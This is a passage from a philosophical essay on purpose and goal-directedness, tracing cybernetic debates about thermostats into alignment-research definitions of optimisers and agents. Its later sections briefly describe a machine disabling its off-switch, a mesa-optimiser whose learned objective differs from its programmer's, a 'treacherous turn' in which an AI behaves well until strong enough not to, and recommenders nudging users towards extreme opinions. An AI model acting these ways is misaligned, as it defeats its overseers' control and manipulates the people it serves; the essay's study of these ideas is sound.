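Tugby explains why philosophers in Nagel's tradition rejected appeals to the designer. They wanted to explain purpose in terms that do not presuppose it, and an intention is already a kind of purpose. They also thought that a system could come about by accident and still organise its behaviour around an outcome. Searle could reply that he was not trying to reduce purpose to mechanism, because he took it as an empirical fact that brains produce states directed at things in the world. That reply avoids the charge of circularity, but it does not explain how a physical system can have a purpose, which is what the cyberneticians had set out to explain.

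Both sides may be right about different meanings of "purpose". Suppose a family leaves for good and forgets to turn off the heating. The thermostat keeps restoring the empty house to 20 °C until the fuel runs out, although the warmth no longer benefits anyone. The cybernetic criteria identify the temperature that the system restores, while Searle's borrowed purpose is what the warmth is for. The third statement of the objection is false if "purpose" means the state that a system restores, but if it means what that state is for, the cyberneticians had no justification for the first statement.

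### Purpose as a matter of degree

Another way to weaken the third statement is to say that a thermostat has very little purpose rather than none. Nagel already ranked systems by the range of disturbances for which they compensate. Lee and McShea go further and argue that it was a mistake throughout the debate to treat goal-directedness as all-or-none. They see it as a continuum that probably combines at least two partly independent properties, persistence and plasticity. A heating system fits their scheme because the temperature of the house moves towards a goal, as a bacterium does, but along a temperature scale instead of through space.

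Range alone is a poor measure of how highly a system is organised towards its goal. Suppose a boiler can warm a house by at most 30 degrees. With the thermostat set to 20 °C, it can keep the house at that temperature whenever the unheated house would be between −10 and 20 °C. A boiler twice as powerful would cope down to −40 °C, so its range would be 60 degrees instead of 30. On Nagel's measure the second system is more highly organised towards its goal, although it differs from the first only in the power of its boiler.

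Ranking systems by how many routes they have to the outcome works better. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, whereas someone who feels cold can shut a window, light a fire, put on a coat or visit a neighbour. But the ranking depends on what counts as a separate route, since a heater with ten power settings could be said to have one way of warming a room or ten.

People cause a different problem for these measures. As Okasha points out, a person may pursue a goal briefly and then change it or give up. A man who starts to learn the piano and stops after a week has shown less persistence than a thermostat that has run for one winter, but few would say that he had less of a purpose. A defender could reply that we should measure his persistence only while he has the goal. But then we need another way to tell when he has it, and the measure was supposed to help us do that.

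Lee and McShea avoid many of these difficulties by not setting a cut-off. They also assume that the goal is outside the system and fairly stable. Their measures may be useful for comparing two species of bacteria, but they don't answer the objection, because someone who thinks the thermostat isn't goal-directed at all can accept every measurement.

McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, accepts a much wider range of cases. He sees no principled way to separate Nagel's independent mechanisms from processes that simply follow natural laws, since an engine's governor follows natural laws too. In his "field theory", nearly all goal-directed things move within a larger external field that guides them. A torpedo follows the sound field around a ship, and a sea turtle follows the earth's magnetic field back to the beach where it hatched. The field has to remain stable long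 enough to redirect whatever strays.

McShea concludes that most proposed large-scale trends in evolution, such as increasing body size, would also be goal-directed if their proposed causes are right. He excludes trends that come only from mathematics, probability or geometry. He accepts that no mind guides evolution and that it need not reach any particular result. Someone who objects to saying that a thermostat has a goal is unlikely to accept that a lineage has one. McShea would answer that his theory describes a structure common to systems that persist and seek, rather than necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal.

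### Requiring self-modification

A defender can instead strengthen the criterion so that a thermostat no longer meets it. Perry required that a response occur because of its result, so that in given circumstances it occurs if it leads to a certain result and not otherwise. A thermostat fails this test because it would respond the same way if the heating made the room colder, and the torpedo fails for a similar reason. The homeostat comes close to passing, since it keeps a setting that holds its magnets in place and abandons one that does not.

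Perry's condition excludes many things that animals do. He accepted that bird migration and food hoarding by squirrels might be automatic responses that natural selection had produced. On his narrower use of "purpose", a squirrel hiding nuts in its first autumn has no purpose unless experience could change what it does. He would not have seen this as a mistake, because he thought it more important to separate automatic from modifiable behaviour than to decide which to call purposeful.

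The condition also admits new machines. Suppose a thermostat records how long the house takes to warm up and switches the heating on earlier the next morning if the house was late in reaching 20 °C. Its response now depends on earlier results, but most people would not change their minds about whether it has purposes. A supporter of the condition could require more thorough self-modification, but many critics are not convinced that even the homeostat has purposes.

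### Requiring goals from within

Powers's contrast between machines and organisms suggests another condition, that the reference value must come from within the system. If this means only that the value must be located inside the device, the torpedo already meets the condition, and a manufacturer could give a thermostat a purpose by removing the dial and fixing the temperature at the factory.

If the system must set its own reference values, it needs a second loop. A heating system might measure the price of electricity and lower its own temperature setting when the price rises. Its higher loop would then set the goal of its lower one, as in Powers's hierarchy. An engineer would have chosen the higher loop's reference value, but an animal doesn't choose its intrinsic reference values either, because its genes set them. Powers could reply that reorganisation lets an animal acquire loops that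 nobody specified. The difference between the heating system and the animal would then depend much more on self-modification than on where the goal originally came from.

### Requiring a represented goal

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a goal-directed process follows an internal program that encodes its endpoint. Nagel objected that this definition would include the knee-jerk reflex, which he thought had no goal. Okasha prefers to ask whether the system has an inner state that represents the goal. He says such a state could produce goal-directed behaviour if, for example, the system compares the represented goal with its actual state and then changes that actual state to match.

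This describes a thermostat well, since its dial setting stands for a temperature. The condition therefore excludes the ball and the river but does not answer the thermostat objection. If "represents" requires more than the dial setting provides, the condition may also exclude a tadpole developing into a frog, unless the tadpole's genes represent the adult. Okasha accepts that the condition may not cover all the cases biologists had in mind, which would confirm his doubt that those cases form a natural kind.

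Experiments on animals suggest a more demanding version. Okasha describes two criteria that Dickinson proposed in 2001. In the first, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food and then devalues the food. If the rat keeps pressing, its behaviour is a habit and not directed at the food. The second is that the rat must be able to learn that a different action has started to produce the food.

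The thermostat does well on the first criterion. If someone turns the dial down to 10 °C, warming the room to 20 °C is no longer its goal, and it stops doing so at once. But it fails the second, because if an electrician connects it to an air conditioner instead of the heating, it never changes its response, even as a cold room gets colder. The homeostat does better, because when a connection is reversed, it switches to new settings until one works.

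Okasha thinks the second criterion is too strict for animals, some of which may act on something like beliefs and desires without learning how each action leads to its reward. He suggests requiring instead that behaviour be so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. This criterion would exclude the thermostat and the homeostat, but he admits that it is vague and leaves room for judgement.

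Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, base their condition on planning. They use the free energy principle, a theory that describes organisms and other self-organising systems as reducing the mismatch between what they expect to sense and what they do sense. A simple system reduces only the present mismatch. A system with a deeper model of the world can also predict what it would sense after each of several possible actions and choose one. Beni and Friston reserve human-like agency for systems that can plan in this way.

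The household thermostat, the torpedo that only turns towards the louder side, and the homeostat all fail this condition, and presumably many simple organisms do too. Beni and Friston do not call the simpler kinds of goal-directedness fake, so they can still say that a bacterium has a simpler kind of goal. But a heating controller could use a weather forecast to simulate several schedules for the next day and choose the one that keeps the house warm at the lowest cost. It would consider the results of actions it may never take, but it would still be a device for heating a house, so a critic who thinks the thermostat's purpose is borrowed will think the same of the controller's.

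### Requiring a good for the system

The conditions so far concern how a system works, so an engineer could in principle build a household appliance that meets them. Bedau appealed to value instead. If a system has to benefit from its own behaviour to count as purposeful, the thermostat, the torpedo and the homeostat don't qualify, but the fox does because it will starve without food.

Bedau's own condition also accepts an intended benefit, so it doesn't exclude a thermostat, whose makers meant it to benefit a household. To separate the fox from the thermostat, the condition would have to require a benefit to the system itself.

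Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, whose account McShea summarises, try to find such a good in the way organisms maintain themselves. An organism's parts produce and repair one another, including the parts that control this production and repair. The heart pumps blood to the lungs, the lungs supply oxygen to the heart, and if either stops, so does the other. The parts therefore act on the organism's behalf in a fairly literal sense. A thermostat does nothing to preserve itself, and the room temperature does not affect whether it continues to exist.

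But the candle flame that Perry excluded in 1917 seems to qualify under this account, because its heat melts the wax and draws in the air that it needs to continue. Mossio and Bich acknowledge that candle flames and hurricanes maintain themselves, though these may not produce enough of their own controlling structure to meet the full condition. They concede that it might be reasonable to call some of these systems teleological, but in a different and much simpler sense than organisms. Another objection, from McShea, is that the account suits systems that stay stable better than those that seek something.

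The condition is also too narrow for much of what animals and people do. A bee that stings an intruder to defend the hive may die, and a hunger striker harms his own body. Their behaviour has a purpose even though it is bad for them. A defender could say that an animal must be the kind of system that maintains itself, but that not every action has to help it do so. The bee and the striker would then meet the condition, but we could no longer use it to identify the purpose of a particular action. For that we would need feedback, plasticity or one of the other criteria.

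### Purpose and prediction

McCarthy distinguished between whether it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine and whether it is useful. It is useful if it helps people understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it. He considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat but of little use, admitting that nobody needs to do so to understand it.

Such language becomes more useful when something goes wrong. When McCarthy's house became too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. The words "believed", "tried" and "couldn't" helped to sort out the possible faults, but an engineer could sort them equally well by asking whether the loop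 had a bad reading, a wrong reference value or a blocked output. McCarthy later approved of an electric blanket's instructions, which warned that putting the control on a radiator would make it "think" the entire room was hot, a warning that a customer can use without knowing anything about control loops.

Conversely, the electrician's advice about lightning was useful but gives us no reason to think that lightning has a purpose. A description in terms of goals can also seem useful while predicting the wrong thing. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. They seem to survey the ground and plan a route, but according to experiments he cites, they decide which way to turn by using a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Someone who credited a spider with a plan would expect it to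 find the prey even if an experimenter changed those lines, and would probably be wrong.

The usefulness of ascribing goals also depends on who is making the prediction. McCarthy noted that even with a complete listing of a program, simulating it might be a billion times too slow, so people would still gain from describing its beliefs and goals. He concluded that all his reasons for ascribing beliefs came from limits on human knowledge. A faster computer would remove some of these reasons. If a program had a goal only because assuming one made it easier to predict, it could therefore lose that goal without itself changing.

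Dennett answers that belief is objective, even though an observer can recognise it only by using the intentional strategy. Whether the strategy would work on a system is a fact about that system, even if no one uses it. The program therefore keeps its goal when its owner gets a new computer. But this answer makes real goals harder to separate from apparent ones, and Okasha reports that Dennett sees no sharp distinction between them. Okasha adds that if a system behaves in every respect as though it had real goals, no experiment could show that it did not.

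For a thermostat, at least, an experimenter can separate the question of how the device behaves from the question of how it is useful to describe it. She can check whether the heating comes on when she opens the window, and whether it would still come on if it made the room colder. The answers are facts about the device, regardless of how much she knows about thermostats or whether she finds it helpful to say that this one wants the room to be warm.

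## Definitions of optimisation in alignment research

Seventeen years after he helped to define purpose in machines, Wiener (1960) warned in *Science* that people might give machines the wrong purposes. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* describes draughts programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener worried about machines that act faster than people can follow. For example, a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. If we cannot step in once the machine has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really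 desire".

This sentence became a standard quotation in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes it alongside the story of King Midas and calls the danger a failure of value alignment. He leaves out Wiener's reason, the speed of the machine. Russell worries more that a very intelligent machine would disable its off-switch, because it could not achieve its objective once switched off.

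His remedy is a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences but is uncertain what they are. Suppose it assigns a plan an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If it first gives her the chance to switch it off, and she does so only when the plan is bad, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable the switch, as long as it expects her to know what she wants.

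Wiener and Russell discuss purposes that somebody deliberately gives a machine. In machine learning, a programmer chooses a score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the network scores well. Nobody writes a purpose into the network, so it might have none, or one that matched the score only during training. To find out which, researchers first had to define what counts as having a purpose, and they usually did so in terms of optimisation.

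### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan worried that programmers might create optimisers without realising it. He wanted a definition they could apply by reading a program, because one reason to identify dangerous optimisers is to avoid running them.

Filan began with a common type of definition, in which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. He included a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which measures optimisation by how small a target a process hits. For example, if only 8 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes are at least as good as the actual one, the process has exerted log2(1,024/8) = 7 bits of optimisation.

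A bottle cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in a bottle, yet it seems to meet this type of definition, because much more water stays in the bottle than would without it. Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser". Filan's second example was his liver, which keeps him alive and so able to earn money, though it would be odd to say that it optimises his bank balance.

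Sommerhoff's directive correlation requires a response to vary with its circumstances, so it excludes the cap, which does the same thing whether the bottle is upright or on its side. Filan's liver does respond to circumstances, since a large meal sends more glucose into the blood and also makes the liver remove more of it. The wrong response might leave Filan too ill to work, so his liver qualifies if we choose "Filan can earn a living" as the focal condition.

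Some comments on Filan's post came close to the older criteria. One suggested that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and connect the sensing to the action. This excludes the bottle cap, and it excludes the liver as an optimiser of money because the liver senses blood, not bank balances. It still admits a thermostat. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with arms and proposed a criterion close to plasticity, that a true optimiser succeeds in a much wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap.

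Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the common definition also excludes systems it should include. He adapted the idea from thought experiments about moral responsibility. In one, Alice decides to kill Bob, unaware that a device in her brain would have made her do it if she had decided otherwise. She seems responsible even though Bob would have died anyway. Similarly, suppose a house has a spare thermostat and heater that take over whenever the first pair fails. Removing the first pair would not make the house colder, so by the common definition the first pair is not optimising anything, even while it alone is heating the house. Directive correlation has the same difficulty, because the spare would keep the house warm if the first heater responded wrongly. One could treat both pairs as a single system, but that requires knowing about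 the spare.

### Optimisation as internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues for defining optimisers by their internal structure. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. In the paper's example, a bottle cap is not an optimiser because it does not search, although the person who designed it was one.

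Hubinger and colleagues' definition counts learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible settings of a network. If the resulting network also searches, say through possible plans, they call it a mesa-optimiser. It then has its own objective, and the problem of inner alignment is to make that objective match the one the programmer chose. Wiener's warning therefore also applies to purposes that arise in training without anyone having put them there.

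Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined purpose by an object's observable behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a system's inputs and outputs cannot make it an optimiser. Their definition therefore excludes the household thermostat, which represents a target temperature but does not compare alternatives, and the simple homing torpedo, which only turns towards the louder side.

The search-based definition can also separate two devices that behave identically. A heating controller that simulates schedules from a weather forecast and picks the cheapest is an optimiser. Suppose its makers run the same search at the factory for every forecast between −20 and 20 °C and store the results in a second controller, which only looks them up. The second controller runs the heating in the same way within that range, but it is not an optimiser. A defender of the definition could reply that the first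 controller would still find a schedule for a forecast of −30 °C, while the second would have no entry. This is a good reason to care about search, since knowing whether a system searches may help us predict what it would do in new conditions. But the difference doesn't affect the people in the house if every forecast falls within the stored range.

The definition is also hard to apply to a trained network. A programmer can point to the loop in her own code that compares schedules, but a network consists of many numbers, and it may be unclear which of them represent an objective or carry out a search. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that avoided his counterexamples and let people determine from a system's workings whether it was an optimiser. He still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

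### Selection and control

Abram Demski, whom Filan credited with the bottle-cap example, objected in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the search definition covers only selection and leaves out a second kind of optimisation, control. In selection, a process can try an option, see how good it is and discard it, as when a program tests many settings for a network. Only the final choice matters. In control, a system acts in the world and gets only one path through it. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, where every turn matters and affects which turns are possible later. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with an imaginary device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back until they find the target.

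We can measure selection by listing the options and comparing the chosen one with an option picked at random. To measure control, we have to say what would have happened on paths the missile never took, and the missile may contain no explicit goal to judge them by. Control therefore raises the questions about counterfactuals and observers that Sommerhoff and Taylor faced. The search definition avoids these questions by excluding control.

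Demski put thermostats clearly on the side of control. He arranged his examples in order:

- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or means of acting.
- A thermostat senses a deviation and corrects it.
- A plant resembles a very complex thermostat, with no part that obviously represents its target.
- A guided missile may also contain a simple model of where its target is, though Demski suspected that it steers by formula and not by search.
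- A chess program is a controller in the game, where it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities.

Only the chess program meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. Demski thought systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage. He also warned that a powerful controller without search could pursue the wrong thing and do serious damage. But it would not plan a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

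Demski suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that rates bottle caps very low and thermostats high. Wallenmaier's 1973 measure of self-regulation, which gives a perfect thermos flask 0 bits, already does roughly this.

The homeostat is hard to classify as selection or control. It tries random settings and discards those that fail, which looks like selection, but each failed setting sends its magnets out of range in the real world. Demski discusses a similar case, in which a player repeatedly chooses among gambling machines with unknown odds. The player learns by trying the machines, but also keeps every win and loss, so Demski counts this as control. By the same reasoning, the homeostat is a controller.

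Demski tried several ways to define the distinction between selection and control exactly. Perfect feedback does not separate them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. His closest attempt was that only the end result matters in selection, whereas every step matters in control. Natural selection does not fit this definition, since it works through the actual lives and deaths of organisms. He ended by considering that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system, and admitted that he remained somewhat confused. The distinction is nevertheless useful for the heating controllers. Both control the house, but the first does so by selecting among simulated schedules, so the quality of its choice depends on how accurate its model of the house is.

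### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint took a third approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020) by refusing to separate the optimiser from what it optimises. For him, an optimising system is a physically closed system that meets three conditions:

1. It tends to evolve towards one of a set of target configurations.
2. It does so from anywhere in a larger set of configurations, the basin of attraction.
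3. It continues to do so despite perturbations.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly reducing (*x*² − 2)². At each step it changes its estimate *x* by

−*s* × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

where *s* is the step size. With *s* = 0.1, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.4, then 1.422, 1.409 and 1.417, closing in on 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the next step starts to correct it. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable they were using. This one is a negative feedback loop, and close to the answer each step corrects 1.6 times the remaining error, so the estimate overshoots and then settles.

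Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, which is too broad. With his step size of 0.001, a negative guess such as −1 leads to −1.414, a guess of 0 stays at 0, and a guess of 30 produces estimates that get further and further away. His point about perturbations still holds for those that stay within the basin.

His verdicts on other cases are:

| System | Optimising system? | Flint's reason |
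|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It reaches the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier blocks it |
| Ball in a valley with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Yes, more strongly | The robot can also lift the ball over a barrier |
| Builders with materials and a plan | Yes | They replace walls that someone removes at night |
| Tree with soil and air | Yes | It grows back after losing a branch |
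| Moving billiard balls | No | Moving one ball changes where they all come to rest |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push it stays in its new orbit |
| Bottle of water with a cap | No | The target set is as large as the basin, and spilt water does not return |
| The universe | No, or extremely weakly | Disordered states are its target, but they make up almost the whole basin |

Flint treats the liver differently. He counts a man, his liver and the economy together as an optimising system that tends towards a higher bank balance, but he thinks it is a mistake to ask which part does the optimising, just as it would be to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This removes Filan's puzzle but gives up part of Filan's aim. Someone deciding whether to run a program wants to know about the program itself, and what the larger system tends towards depends on where she runs it.

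The bottle is excluded in the table only because Flint chose "inside" as the target for the water. If the target is "at the bottom" instead, the bottle and water form an optimising system much like a ball in a valley, because the water soon returns to the bottom from wherever it was when someone shakes the capped bottle. The cap makes this system more robust, because the water can return even after someone has turned the bottle upside down.

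Flint proposes three ways to compare optimising systems. Robustness is how many kinds of perturbation a system can withstand, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on, which is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory might make it take the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change would move the bottom of a valley.

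### The ball and the heated room

A ball in a bowl passes Flint's test for the same reasons as the ball in a valley. Flint mentions a heat regulator only in passing, to argue that we may ignore that it will eventually wear out. His definition requires a closed system, so to apply it to the heated room we have to include the heater, its fuel and the air outside. The table shows where three versions of the room settle, whatever their starting temperature.

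| Room | −10 °C outside | −20 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Heating off | −10 °C | −20 °C |
| Heater stuck on, adding 30 degrees | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Thermostat set to 20 °C, gain of 99 | 19.7 °C | 19.6 °C |

In steady weather, each of the three rooms settles at a single temperature from a wide range of starting temperatures, and returns to it after someone briefly opens a window. By Flint's definition, even the room with no heating is an optimising system, with the outdoor temperature as its target. Only the room with the thermostat keeps nearly the same target when the weather changes. A ball returns to the lowest point of its bowl after a push, but if the bowl is tilted and stays tilted, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. Flint can call the room with the thermostat more robust than the other two. It is also easy to retarget by turning the dial, but so is the room with the stuck heater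 if the heater's power is adjustable.

Whether the unheated room counts as an optimising system depends on how we describe it. If we record only its temperature, a wide range of starting values shrinks to one. If we record the position and speed of every atom in the room and the air outside, the system is moving towards the most common kind of arrangement, which was Flint's reason for excluding the universe. At that level of detail the ball does the same, because its energy ends up as heat in the valley. Flint describes the ball by its position and the universe by all its particles, but his definition includes no rule for choosing between such descriptions. Nagel's independence condition had a similar weakness, since whether a pendulum meets it depends on which variables we list.

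### Flint and the older definitions

The conditions in Flint's definition correspond closely to earlier ones:

| Flint | Directive correlation | Plasticity and persistence |
|---|---|---|
| A broad basin of starting configurations | A range of values for the coenetic variable | Different starting points or routes |
| A smaller target set | A focal condition that mismatched responses would miss | One outcome, with no condition on its size |
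| The same target despite perturbations | No separate clause, but a disturbance can itself be a coenetic variable | Persistence |
| No need to separate the system into parts | A response and circumstances that a common cause changes | No separation for Braithwaite, but independent variables for Nagel |

Flint's first three conditions are therefore nearly the same as plasticity and persistence. Both include the ball, whereas directive correlation excludes it. Flint's definition and directive correlation also differ on a snake's strike, which is directively correlated with the frog's position. In Flint's terms, the snake and frog tend towards a state where the frog is caught, and they do so from many starting positions, but moving the frog during the strike takes them out of the basin of attraction.

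Ashby came closest to Flint's view as a whole. He treated organism and environment as one system and accepted that a pendulum seeks the centre. Flint doesn't cite Ashby, Sommerhoff, Braithwaite or Nagel, and a long review published beneath his essay doesn't mention the older work either. Flint compares his definition with Yudkowsky's and with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time. Ashby's fields belong to the same mathematics, so Flint could easily have reached a similar definition independently.

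Later posts on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, still link to these essays. *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) links to Demski's, while *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025) and *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (March 2026) link to Flint's. *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (May 2025), which is about a principle from control theory, also links to Flint's.

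A reviewer commenting beneath *The ground of optimization* argues that Flint mostly renamed the attractor, a standard idea in dynamical systems theory. The reviewer calls his condition about perturbations redundant, because a perturbed system that is still in its basin of attraction will still reach the target. The condition is redundant if the description of the system includes everything that might disturb it. A colder night is then another starting point, and the room with the stuck heater has a smaller basin for 20 °C than it seemed to have.

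The reviewer's main complaint is that Flint's definition leaves out learning. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If researchers studied the dangers of all optimising systems, they would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which require very different solutions from AI. Flint could accept this, since he had said that agents are only some of the optimising systems, but he had not explained what distinguishes them from the others. The reviewer's condition would exclude the ball and the ordinary thermostat. It is less clear whether it would exclude the homeostat, which can find a stable setting after Ashby reverses a connection but keeps nothing from its earlier searches.

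## Definitions of agency by adaptation, prediction and frame of reference

Flint left open what separates agents from other optimising systems, such as trees and balls in valleys. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and several universities have tried to define the difference. Like the cyberneticians, who asked which systems were purposeful, they have had to decide how to classify the thermostat.

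### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the whole rule by which a system chooses its actions, such as "heat whenever the room is below 20 °C". A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

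In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

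The table shows how the better choice changes if an experimenter alters the ice or moves the cheese.

| *p* (lands where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance if it steps right | Chance if it steps left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Kenton and colleagues represent this as a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. It contains the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, along with the rule, or "mechanism", that determines each one. These mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness *p* and the cheese's usual place *q*. The experimenter changes *p* or *q* and keeps the new value for many trials, because moving the cheese once without warning would give the mouse no chance to learn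 about the change. The experimenter then checks whether the policy changes.

She can identify the mouse's goal by cutting connections. If she hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse lands, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Or she can make the mouse land at random, whatever it chooses. If its policy still changed whenever she changed *q*, it could not be changing to get the cheese. Given enough interventions of this kind, an algorithm can identify which variables are choices and which are goals, without anyone specifying in advance where the agents are. The proof makes the strong assumption that an agent always switches to a best policy and never switches between equally good ones.

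A household thermostat alone is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. In their test, the experimenter changes what the thermostat's actions do, whereas in Powers's test she disturbs the temperature. If she alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. It responds to the temperature but keeps the same policy when the heater changes. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the altered heater.

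They take the same view of AI systems that learn from rewards. A network that no longer changes after training is generally not an agent by their definition, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different network in a different environment. A trained network that had learned to detect when its actions stopped working and try others would presumably be an exception.

### What the adaptation test adds

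Perry set almost the same requirement in 1917, and Dickinson's second criterion for animals is also close to it. Kenton and colleagues describe their definition as either an alternative to the cybernetic definitions or an elaboration of them, depending on how one interprets the cybernetic ones. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition under the name "functional agency" and cites the 1943 paper for what functional agency has in common with human agency.

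The new definition's main addition is the creation process. Searle's idea of a purpose borrowed from people fits a thermostat but not a network whose behaviour nobody planned. Under the new definition, a process without a mind can supply the purpose, as long as it would have produced something else if the effects had been different. Natural selection and network training both meet that condition.

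But this test gives the same result for a bottle cap as for the thermostat. The cap isn't an agent by itself, but it is when considered together with its makers, because they would have made it wider for a wider bottle. Sommerhoff and Demski had separated things that respond to their circumstances from things that don't, and this test doesn't distinguish between them.

The homeostat adapts to a reversed connection, but it may fail the stricter test in which the experimenter disconnects its choices from their effects. If the uniselectors no longer influenced the magnets, a magnet that had run out of range would stay there, and the machine would keep stepping through settings that had no effect.

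The test is more informative about a system that recommends articles or videos. Such a system may learn to nudge people towards extreme opinions, because people who hold them click more predictably. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it gains nothing by changing the real user. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build the model from records of real users. If people's opinions shifted differently in response to what they saw, the records would change, and so would the model built from them and the policy that the system learned. The policy therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which is a reason to think that the influence is not just a side effect.

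### Comparing a goal with a list of reactions

The approach in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) needs only a record of what a system did. An observer describes the system both as a device and as an agent, and compares how well the two descriptions predict its behaviour. A device description is a list of reactions to inputs, while an agent description is a goal and the assumption that the system usually does what serves the goal best. In the general version of the theory, the observer initially gives shorter descriptions more weight.

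The observer begins with even odds. If *G* is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed actions, and *D* is the probability from the device descriptions, then Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = *G*/(*G* + *D*)

In one test, a triangle in a small maze goes straight to a magenta balloon. In the agent descriptions, its goal is to reach that balloon or one of three others, while in the device descriptions it can react only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead. Converted from logarithms, the published figures give the triangle's moves a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent descriptions and about 1 in 77 million under the device descriptions, so the odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

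In another test, the triangle turns whenever it meets a wall. The method classes it as a device, although Orseau and colleagues admit that someone might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. The result doesn't rule out that description, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the calculation never compared it with the list of reactions.

Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case. The rule "If the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description has a clear advantage. In the formula, *G* and *D* are then roughly equal and the probability stays near one half. Observing the thermostat for longer wouldn't help, as long as both descriptions predict the same switching.

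Orseau and colleagues add a calculation to Dennett's and McCarthy's reply to the thermostat objection. Dennett never specified how many successful predictions it takes to count something as a believer, whereas here each observation changes the odds that a system is an agent by a definite amount. The calculation also counts against calling a falling stone an agent, because someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. But Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective, because it depends on what the observer already knows and how much she can compute.

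The two definitions classify trained networks differently. *Agents and Devices* discusses the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, a network that plays at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so there is a strong case for describing the network as an agent. By the adaptation test, however, it is not an agent, because it is frozen and would keep making the same moves if someone changed the rules so that the winner lost.

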